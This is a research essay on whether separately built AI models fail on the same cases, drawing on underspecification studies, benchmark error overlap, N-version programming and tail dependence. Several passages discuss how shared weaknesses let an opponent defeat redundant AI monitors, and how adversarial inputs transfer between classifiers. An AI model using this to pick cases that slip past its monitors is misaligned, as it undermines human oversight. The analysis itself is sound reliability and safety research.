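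Teney and colleagues complain that many studies select models by in-distribution accuracy and so discard models that would have done better after the shift. If developers select their products the same way, and the extra accuracy comes from a single shortcut, selection makes the products more alike. But if different models use different shortcuts, selection could leave them with quite separate weaknesses. Teney and colleagues didn't examine which features their models relied on, and they suggest this as further work.

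The scatter in the hospital results may even help someone combining models. If one classifier keeps its 95% accuracy at the new hospital and another drops to 50%, they can fail together on at most 5% of patches, whereas two that drop to 50% could fail together on up to half. All of these classifiers might have scored 95% at the old hospitals, so nobody could have used that accuracy to tell the safe pair from the dangerous one.

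Agreement could help to tell them apart, since measuring it needs no labels, but it can mislead when models share a shortcut. The two tube readers agree on every picture at every hospital, so anyone who took this to mean that their accuracy was unchanged would expect 90% and get 50%. Baek and colleagues offer some evidence against this happening on a large scale, because on both shifts where accuracy on the original data was not linearly related to accuracy on the shifted data, agreement showed no linear relationship either. But they looked at whole test sets, which can hide the inverted groups that OODSelect finds.

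Researchers could check this directly with little extra work, because OODSelect already requires a record of which models got which examples right, which is all they need to calculate κ for each pair. Suppose strong models miss 40% of the selected X-rays and weak ones miss 30%. The accuracy correlation would be the same whether two strong models missed the same 40% or made independent errors and so failed together on only 16%.

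## Whether models agree when no shared data settles the answer

Two models can agree or disagree even when nobody knows the right answer. Research suggests two opposite predictions about which will happen. If training data don't determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar cases, then models that agree on familiar cases should disagree on new ones. But if developers train their models with much the same text and methods, the models may give the same answers on new cases too.

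### Identical training, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that all do equally well in distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. The training data don't determine which of these models results, so the outcome depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

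They distinguish underspecification from the problem of a spurious feature that a model must use to get the best score. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Two classifiers trained identically on those pictures should share that defect, so they would tend to fail on the same pictures. If the training procedure is underspecified, the two classifiers should have different defects and tend to fail on different pictures.

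D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase comes from the kinds of object in ObjectNet, since pairs disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures of the 113 kinds that both collections contain.

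They found the same thing in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies were almost identically calibrated on all four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the fifth.

Results for the language model BERT are more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at the task. They all tended to associate professions with women or men in line with American employment figures, but how strongly they relied on this stereotype depended on the random seed, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

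The ObjectNet copies also shared many errors. They averaged 25.9% accuracy and agreed on 49.1% of pictures. Both can have been right on at most 25.9% of pictures, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. By similar reasoning, they gave the same wrong answer on between 8% and 16% of pictures for ImageNet as a whole. When both copies were wrong about an ObjectNet picture, they gave the same wrong label at least 31% of the time, while two random guesses among even 113 labels would match less than 1% of the time.

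The copies disagreed more often on the unfamiliar pictures and also made more identical mistakes. Both predictions can hold at once, because when the copies share fewer right answers, disagreements and identical mistakes can both increase. But these copies had the same training data, design and method, and models from different developers might have less in common.

### What separately developed models share

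On questions with an answer key, models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues used regression to separate possible reasons for this agreement. On Helm, the regression gives an agreement rate of about 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company, and 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The order is reversed on the HuggingFace leaderboard, where the rate is 54% for two average models with the same company and base architecture, and 45% for two more accurate but unrelated models. Accuracy and shared origin both matter, but we can't assume that either one always matters more.

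Some pairs of models made the same mistakes for no apparent reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A buyer who chose both models because they came from different companies would have gained almost no protection against shared errors.

The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou therefore use the other models in their sample to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They also ask every model each question five times, giving up to 25 pairings of answers per question for each pair of models. Shared failure was still above chance on average after they adjusted the baseline.

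The similarity measure that Goel and colleagues developed shows what goes wrong with correcting for chance when there is no answer key. It has the same form as κ, but the observed part is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew an option at random according to its own stated probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding up the results. No answer key is needed. The expected part is

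a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × (average of 1/(number of options − 1)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. That does need an answer key.

Suppose two models have an observed agreement of 0.70 on questions with four options. If both give the correct option a probability of 83% on average, their expected agreement is also about 0.70, so their similarity is about zero. If both average 25%, which is no better than guessing, their expected agreement is 0.25 and their similarity is 0.6. On a new kind of question, we could measure the agreement but wouldn't know whether it came from competent models that err independently or from models that do no better than guessing but tend to choose the same wrong answers.

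Kim and colleagues also studied a task where people can reasonably disagree. They had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Measuring this doesn't require knowing who deserved an interview. But random ranking is a poor comparison, because competent recruiters would also agree in rejecting some unsuitable applicants.

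### Forecasts

Forecasting questions go further, because at first nobody knows the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* finds an error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and concludes that they are effectively one forecaster with some noise. That conclusion is too strong because of how the paper measures error.

A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, so the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, two forecasters might ignore the questions and each toss a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. If half the questions resolve yes, both will have errors near −0.5 on those questions and near +0.5 on the rest. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.01 for each forecaster's probabilities, so their errors correlate at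 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96, even though their forecasts are independent.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect for the real models. Call the variance of a model's errors v. It equals the average squared error minus the square of the average error. For GPT-4o this is 0.183 − 0.118², or about 0.169, and the average for the three models is about 0.163. Let V be the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.25 if half the questions resolve yes, and let d be the gap between a model's average forecast on questions that resolved yes and on those that resolved no. If two similar models' forecasts are unrelated once the outcome is known, their errors will still have a correlation of

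V(1 − d)²/v.

If the models were well calibrated apart from a constant lean towards yes, d would be 1 − v/V, or 0.35, and the formula would give 0.65. But the models were overconfident on middling questions. If that raised d to 0.5, the formula would give 0.38. If only 28% of the questions resolved yes, V would be 0.20 and the 0.65 would rise to 0.81, above the observed correlation.

Most of the 0.77 may therefore come from the shared outcome, and we can't tell from the published figures how much would remain without it. We could find out by correlating the forecasts themselves, separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, and the data already exist. The correlation between models' errors in rating résumés has the same weakness, because Kim and colleagues measure every model's error against the same human rating.

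*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also finds that the models' average errors across five subject areas resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared (a correlation of 0.87). It suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but the resemblance could also arise because people and models were scored against the same outcomes. If an unusual number of technology questions resolved no, both would appear too optimistic about technology.

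### Rough numerical estimates

A better test of shared error comes from Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analyse 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 such problems. They measure error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 100 million for a true value of one million has an error of 2. They then split each error into three parts:

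error = overall bias + the model's additional average error on that question + the random error of a single answer.

A typical model's average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in its errors, so averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%.

Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83 between two models' average errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič noticed that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself would make the errors correlate. After they removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme questions, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69. Removing the trend also corrects most of the problem that affects the forecasting study, because it removes the part of each error that depends linearly on the true value. The remaining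 correlation measures how similar the models' estimates are among questions with similar true answers.

The cause is uncertain. Models may have learned the same false facts from similar text, or some questions may lead everyone to overlook the same thing. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, which counts against shared ancestry as the main explanation.

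Teams that combined five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of teams that each repeated one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. When five copies of a model discussed their answers for two rounds, the spread of answers within teams fell by 93%, while the error they shared on each question was almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers might have mistaken the close agreement for confirmation that they were right.

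All the models in the study were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning. The results may not apply to the most capable systems, especially since reasoning seems to change the kinds of errors a model makes.

### Does randomness make models independent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested reasoning models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini on exam questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. They divide error into a systematic part and a random part:

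error = bias² + variance.

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose in every task they tested as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, but larger models weren't consistently more or less incoherent. They suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

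If they are right, that is encouraging for anyone who relies on several models, because random errors in one model are independent of random errors in another. Two monitors that each fail at random, with a 20% chance on any case, will fail together on only 4% of cases.

Errors can be random within each model and still coincide across models. Suppose two monitors each have a 60% chance of failing on any case in a difficult third of the cases, and never fail on the rest. Each fails on 20% of all cases, but both fail together on 12%, three times as often as independent monitors would, because the same cases are difficult for both. A tester who ran one monitor repeatedly on a difficult case would see its answer change and might wrongly conclude that a second monitor would catch its mistakes.

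The Fermi results show the same pattern in real models. After Fortuna and Bertalanič controlled for question and experimental run, answers from the same model were essentially uncorrelated, but different models still made large errors on the same questions. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random. Answers within a team became over four times as spread out, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%.

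Systematic error doesn't imply that models fail together, since one model might always be wrong about chemistry and another always wrong about law. To find out whether two models fail together, researchers have to run both several times on the same questions and compare their failure rates question by question. High incoherence, meaning that a model's errors vary from run to run, limits how often two models can fail together on a given question, because neither fails every time. But their failure rates could still rise on the same questions. For example, prolonged reasoning during a long crisis could make every model erratic at once.

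### Prompts with no right answer

Bias and variance are defined relative to a target, so Hägele and colleagues acknowledge limits on what they can measure about open-ended goals. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used no target in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 prompts that real users might write and that have no single correct answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and a score near 0 means the answers are unrelated.

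Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, though the researchers say this is only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers warn that groups of models may not be truly diverse if their training overlaps.

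The choice of baseline matters because two answers to the same prompt will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average in the original study is therefore about what we'd expect from models with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs also scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. The original study's pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

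Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example, in which metaphors about time supposedly fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. In answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and there were many less common comparisons. In a set of answers supplied by the original researchers, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. The river is dominant in both sets, but the answers don't fall into two groups. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and asking the models differently made their answers more varied.

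Neither study compared the models with people, who might also choose river metaphors. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who did make that comparison on creative tasks and found language models' answers much more alike than people's. This makes it less likely that the prompts alone explain the similarity. But choosing the same metaphor isn't a mistake, and models that do so may or may not overlook the same dangers. Tieman and Markou found that similarity of meaning in such answers had almost no relation to shared failures on benchmarks once they controlled for ability.

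### One pair that looks independent

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, report one pair of models that seem to go wrong on quite different questions. They had 47 people put 62 questions to ten systems and rate how faithfully each answer matched a reference answer written by experts. Eight systems departed from the references in nearly the same pattern across questions, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.95. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed closest to the references, and the correlation between their departures was only 0.12.

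With 62 questions, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, so it is low even allowing for chance. It is low partly because the two models did well in different subjects. On a scale where 0% is a perfect match, Gemini's average deviation was 26% on reasoning questions and 83% on professional knowledge, while Claude's was 40% and 46%.

Because each question had only one reference, an answer that deviated from it could be correct and still get a low rating. The eight other systems, which included GPT-5.2, averaged less than 2 out of 5, which is lower than random ratings would have averaged. This is surprising for such capable systems and suggests that the ratings depended partly on something other than correctness. Aledhari and colleagues reply that a preference for one style should have affected all questions about equally, whereas the gap between the two groups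 of systems ranged from zero to 73 points. That is a reasonable argument against a uniform preference, but a style might suit some questions and not others. The raters had also collected the answers themselves, so they might have recognised some of them even after the systems' names were removed.

In the forecasting study, the errors of earlier Claude and Gemini models correlated at 0.74. The newer versions may be less alike, but the two studies also measure very different things, and the shared outcome inflates the forecasting figure. Neither figure measures how independent Claude and Gemini are in general. If an organisation used the 0.12 to justify choosing this pair to guard against an unfamiliar danger, it would be relying on how closely their answers resembled 62 reference texts.

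### How close these tasks come to a novel decision

Most of these tasks have a correct answer that the model lacks. A Fermi problem has a true value, and events eventually settle a forecasting question. Many of the forecasting questions had already been settled when the models answered them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested models in 2025 on questions resolved since 2019, and it flags 27% of those questions as ones whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data.

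The open-ended prompts have no right answer, but their form is familiar. People have compared time to a river for centuries, so models trained on human writing can agree by repeating a convention. Résumés also have a familiar form, so models can agree about them in the same way. A decision about an unprecedented attack on a water supply would have no settled answer or close precedent, and, unlike the choice of a metaphor, it would have serious consequences.

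Conventions may explain much of the agreement in these studies, but they would offer less guidance in a novel decision. Underspecification could then make models differ more, as the copies' different reactions to an unfamiliar camera suggest. But models that lack a precedent may still share a default. In the Fermi study, all 15 models skewed their estimates towards a middling size, typically around two million, overestimating smaller quantities and underestimating larger ones. This trend explained only about a sixth of their question-by-question errors, but it shows that models which don't know an answer can err in the same direction without copying any particular text.

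I expect separately developed models to agree on a novel decision more often than independent judges would, though none of these correlations shows how much more often. Researchers could get closer to an answer by inventing emergencies with no obvious historical parallel and asking several models and a panel of qualified people to choose between the same few actions. The people's rate of agreement would be the baseline that the open-ended studies lacked. If the models agreed far more often than the people did, a second model's approval would add little to the first's, whichever action was right.

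## Whether average error correlation predicts joint failure in rare or chosen cases

An error correlation is an average over a set of cases, so it can be close to zero even if every model fails on the same few cases. These shared failures hardly matter while those cases stay rare, but a crisis might consist mostly of such cases, and an opponent would look for them.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

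### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assume that programmers work separately and ask how often their programs fail together. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on case x. Two programs drawn at random both fail on that case with probability θ(x)², because nothing connects them. Averaged over the cases that users supply, the joint failure rate is

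E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It can't be negative, so pairs of separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every case is equally difficult. Dividing the variance by E[θ](1 − E[θ]) gives the correlation between the programs' errors.

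We can apply the formula to AI models by treating them as draws from all the models that developers might have trained. If θ is 0.1 on every case, the correlation is 0. Suppose instead that θ is 0.1 on half of the cases and 0.9 on the other half. The average failure rate is then 0.5, so two models that failed independently would both fail on 0.25 of cases. In fact, both fail on (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41 of cases, and the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

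On the easy half alone, the same models' errors have zero correlation because difficulty is constant. The correlation is also zero on the hard half alone, but two models fail together there 81% of the time. Independence measured on the easy cases would therefore still hold in a crisis made up of hard ones, but it would offer little protection.

Whether models fail independently depends on the distribution of cases as well as on the models. Engineers treat reliability the same way. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. They add that the standard statistical methods couldn't predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

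Even small differences in difficulty between inputs matter when failures are rare. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as a single program. Because some inputs are harder than others, it is only about 100 times as reliable. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

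Adding programs to a majority vote can also make a wrong answer more likely, for example in a crisis that most models would get wrong. If 60% of the population fails on some input, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 83% of the time.

### Models made by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw all their programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the programs to come from different methods, which may find different cases difficult. If method A fails on case x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), the joint failure rate is

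E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose models of kind A fail 10% of the time on the first half of the cases and 90% on the second, while models of kind B do the reverse. One model of each kind will fail together on 9% of cases, compared with 25% if their errors were independent and 41% for two models of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller conclude that joint failure can, in theory, be rarer than it would be under independence. The earlier pair of tumour classifiers, which had learned opposite associations between colour and disease, would be an example.

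The mixed pair is also less affected by changes in which cases occur. Two models of kind A fail together 81% of the time if they get only the cases that are hard for them, but the mixed pair fails together 9% of the time on either half of the cases. The mixed pair could still often fail together on a third kind of case that is hard for both methods.

Testing can reduce this kind of diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. The same could happen to AI models if their developers all correct failures on the same public benchmarks. The models would improve on those cases but keep any shared weaknesses that the benchmarks don't cover.

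### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

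Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

An average over all pairs would hide how widely the pairs differed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once. Another Californian program failed on 260 inputs, but none of the nine Virginian programs failed on any of those.

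Joint failures occurred on about one input in 800, so a small test of 200 random inputs would have had a 78% chance of containing none.

Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. Knight and Leveson also caution that their result may not apply to other programs and doesn't show that using several versions is useless.

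Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

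They also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program, but the benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. For the overall average to be 131, the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program's 387.

These figures are roughly what we'd see if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 420 or so inputs and joint failures were otherwise very rare. Any group containing two of the 18 would then gain almost nothing from voting. This pattern is an inference from the totals, but Ron and colleagues report that the failures concentrate in a few recurring bugs.

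Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson used the same specification and thought that none of their students' common faults came from ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right, some of the "failures" may be reasonable readings of the specification that differ from the reference program's. The programs would still act alike, but differing from the reference program wouldn't prove that they were all wrong.

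### A rare case that the correlation misses

Suppose ten models make independent errors on 10% of cases, except that one case in 1,000 defeats all of them. Each model's error rate is then 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.1009. Any two models fail together on 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.01099 of cases. The correlation between their errors is

(0.01099 − 0.1009²) / (0.1009 × 0.8991) ≈ 0.009.

Most testers would treat a correlation that small as zero, and they would need nearly 50,000 test cases to measure it at about two standard errors from zero. Yet all ten models fail together in about one case in 1,000, compared with about one in nine billion if their failures were independent.

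Counting the cases that every model gets wrong is a much better way to detect rare joint failures than measuring average error correlation. If about 1 in 1,000 cases is like this, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Testers can therefore find a shared weakness that appears this often in testing without calculating any correlations.

Counting failures directly becomes impractical as they get rarer. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need to see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for no more than once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. All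 of these calculations also require test cases representative of actual use.

### Questions that defeat every language model

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares direct counts with predictions from pairs of models. It begins by proving that figures for pairs can't determine how often three or more models fail together. The proof uses an example with three models, each equally likely to be among those that fail:

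| Models that fail | Share of cases in situation 1 | Share of cases in situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

In both situations, each model fails half the time and each pair fails together in 25% of cases, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three models fail together in 25% of cases in situation 2 and never in situation 1. If one model's objection is enough to stop a dangerous action, every dangerous action is stopped in situation 1, but a quarter get through in situation 2. If the majority decides, situation 1 is worse, because the majority is wrong in 75% of cases instead of 25%. Someone who knew only the correlations couldn't tell which situation was more dangerous under either arrangement.

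The study then tests up to 67 language models from 21 developer families on questions with definite answers. Its predictions assume that each question has a difficulty shared by all models, plus some variation specific to each model, and that both follow bell curves. The predictions match the average rate at which pairs of models fail together.

| Test | Models | Questions that defeated every model | Rate | Rate predicted from pairs | Ratio (90% interval) |
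|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.1% | 2.5 (1.7 to 3.4) |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 0.5% | 8.3 (4.5 to 16) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 (1.5 to 6.2) |

A more detailed prediction for MATH-500, which gives each pair of models its own correlation, is 2.3%. The ratio of 8.3 for MATH-Hard is partly due to the lower correlation measured there. With the MATH-500 correlation, the ratio would be 3.3.

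The paper also explains why the ratios of 30 and 32 in some of its calculations are far too high. Those calculations use the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores (0.53 on MATH-500) instead of the correlation between the underlying bell curves (0.78). The lower figure makes the models seem much more independent than they are. With the correct correlation, the prediction is still too low, but by a factor of two or three.

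The gap grows with the number of models. For two models, the prediction is right by construction. In random groups of the 67 models, the ratio rises steadily with group size, reaching 2.5 for the full set.

Wrong answer keys could explain the gap on the mathematics questions. If a key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong, so every model may appear to fail the question. The predictions for MATH-500 were seven or eight questions that every model fails, compared with the 17 observed. If nine or ten of the 17 had a wrong key, or had correct answers that the automatic grader rejected, the excess would disappear. The paper doesn't report an audit of the MATH-500 keys.

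The programming results are harder to explain this way. The study kept only problems where a known correct solution passed the tests, which should exclude most problems with impossible tests. The interval for the programming ratio also excludes 1, but the result is based on only five problems. So some of the excess is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

The format of a test can also affect how often models fail together. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, there was no question that they all got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. This share ranged from 4% to 24% depending on how strictly a panel of five language models judged the answers. The smaller number of models may account for part of the difference between the two formats.

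Much of the evidence on error correlation, including Kim and colleagues' results, comes from multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses make joint failure less likely. Ten models guessing at random among four options would all be wrong only 6% of the time. These tests may therefore understate how often every model would fail at an open-ended decision in a crisis.

### Tail dependence and the lesson from credit markets

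The predictions in the 67-model study are too low because the bell-curve model assumes that each AI system has some separate chance of success even on very hard questions. As more systems are added, the predicted chance that they all fail falls towards zero. But if some cases make every system fail, the joint failure rate can't fall below the share of those cases. In the earlier example with one such case in 1,000, adding a hundred more systems wouldn't get the rate below one in 1,000.

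Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. Statisticians measure it as the probability that one quantity passes a threshold given that another has, as the threshold becomes more and more extreme. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation below 1, this probability falls to zero. They can therefore be strongly correlated in ordinary conditions and still be almost independent in the most extreme events.

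Credit analysts ran into this difficulty when they valued bundles of loans with the Gaussian copula, a formula that combines separate default risks through a correlation based on bell curves. The riskiest shares in a bundle lose money as soon as a few borrowers default, while the safest lose money only if a great many do. To match market prices, analysts had to enter a higher correlation for the safest shares than for the riskiest, so no single correlation described both a few defaults and a great many.

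The language models show a similar pattern. Their measured correlation on MATH-500 is 0.78, but a correlation of 0.89 is needed to reproduce the number of questions they all got wrong. Using 0.78 to estimate the risk that all the models fail together would be a mistake, as would using the correlation from ordinary defaults to price protection against a financial crisis.

Tail dependence alone doesn't fully explain the gap, however. The study also fitted a Clayton copula, a formula that includes tail dependence, to the same pairwise failures. It predicted that all the models would be wrong together on 2.6% of questions, half the observed rate. The paper concludes that the rest of the gap comes from a group of questions that every model gets wrong. If so, finding those questions and working out what they have in common would help more than a better formula for the correlation.

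### When an opponent chooses the case

With random cases, the joint failure rate of two models is the average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x), the chance that both fail on case x. An opponent who can choose the case will look for one where that chance is highest. Suppose one pair of models has a 1% chance of failing together on every case, while another pair always fails together on 1% of cases and never on the rest. An ordinary test gives both pairs a joint failure rate of 1%. An opponent needs about 100 attempts to defeat the first pair, which may be enough to raise an alarm. An opponent who has found one of the cases where the second pair fails can defeat that pair every time.

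The average rate still determines how long a random search takes. If one random input in 10,000 makes both models fail, an opponent will need about 10,000 tries to find one. That may be difficult if each try is a physical attack, but it's easy if the opponent can run copies of the models in private.

Research on image classifiers shows that an opponent may not need those copies. Small changes to a picture, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. The altered picture often fools other classifiers too, including some with a different design or different training pictures. An opponent can therefore prepare an attack on one model and use it against another, although this doesn't always work and tends to be less reliable than attacking the second model directly. Two classifiers could make quite different mistakes on ordinary photographs and still be vulnerable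 to the same alterations, which an ordinary test set doesn't contain.

The simplified model that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy lines helps to show when an attack should transfer. In the earlier example, an accidental shift left a classifier with 76% accuracy, while a shift of the same size in the worst direction left it with 58%. Suppose a second classifier was equally accurate before the attack. Let c measure how similarly the two weigh their inputs, from 0 for unrelated weights to 1 for identical ones. After an attack designed for the first classifier, the second has an accuracy of

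Φ(0.7 − 0.5c),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which reverses the probit transform. This gives 58% if c is 1, 66% if c is 0.6, and 76% if c is 0. In the last case, the attack does no more harm to the second classifier than an accident would.

### How much diversity costs an attacker

A defender of diversity can reply that it may be enough to make attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice, even if joint failure remains possible. In the simplified model, an opponent can attack two classifiers with unrelated weights by shifting inputs in a direction halfway between the ones in which each is weakest. A shift of the original size then lowers the accuracy of both only to about 64%. Lowering both to 58% takes a shift √2 times as large, or about 41% larger. For N unrelated classifiers, the shift must be √N times as large, so lowering all of ten classifiers to 58% takes a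 shift about three times the original size.

That is a real but modest gain for the cost of ten classifiers, and it depends on their having different weaknesses.

In the coding experiment, the average program failed on 387 of a million inputs, so an opponent trying random inputs would need roughly 2,600 tries to defeat it. For over two thirds of the groups of three programs, a million tries produced no input that defeated the majority. The other groups were about as easy to defeat as a single program. Diversity therefore made a random attack much harder in most groups but hardly any harder in the rest, and only a test of joint failure could show which groups were harder to defeat.

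An opponent who knows what caused the shared bugs can skip most of that search. If ambiguous wording in the specification caused many of them, as Ron and colleagues think, anyone with a copy could start with the ambiguous passages.

Altering the inputs can also prevent some failures without changing the programs. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the student programs fail, altered them slightly and ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%. This method would stop some attacks by an opponent who had found a failing input, but not those that used the most persistent faults. None of these experiments included an opponent who could adapt to the defence, so their results are probably too favourable to the defender.

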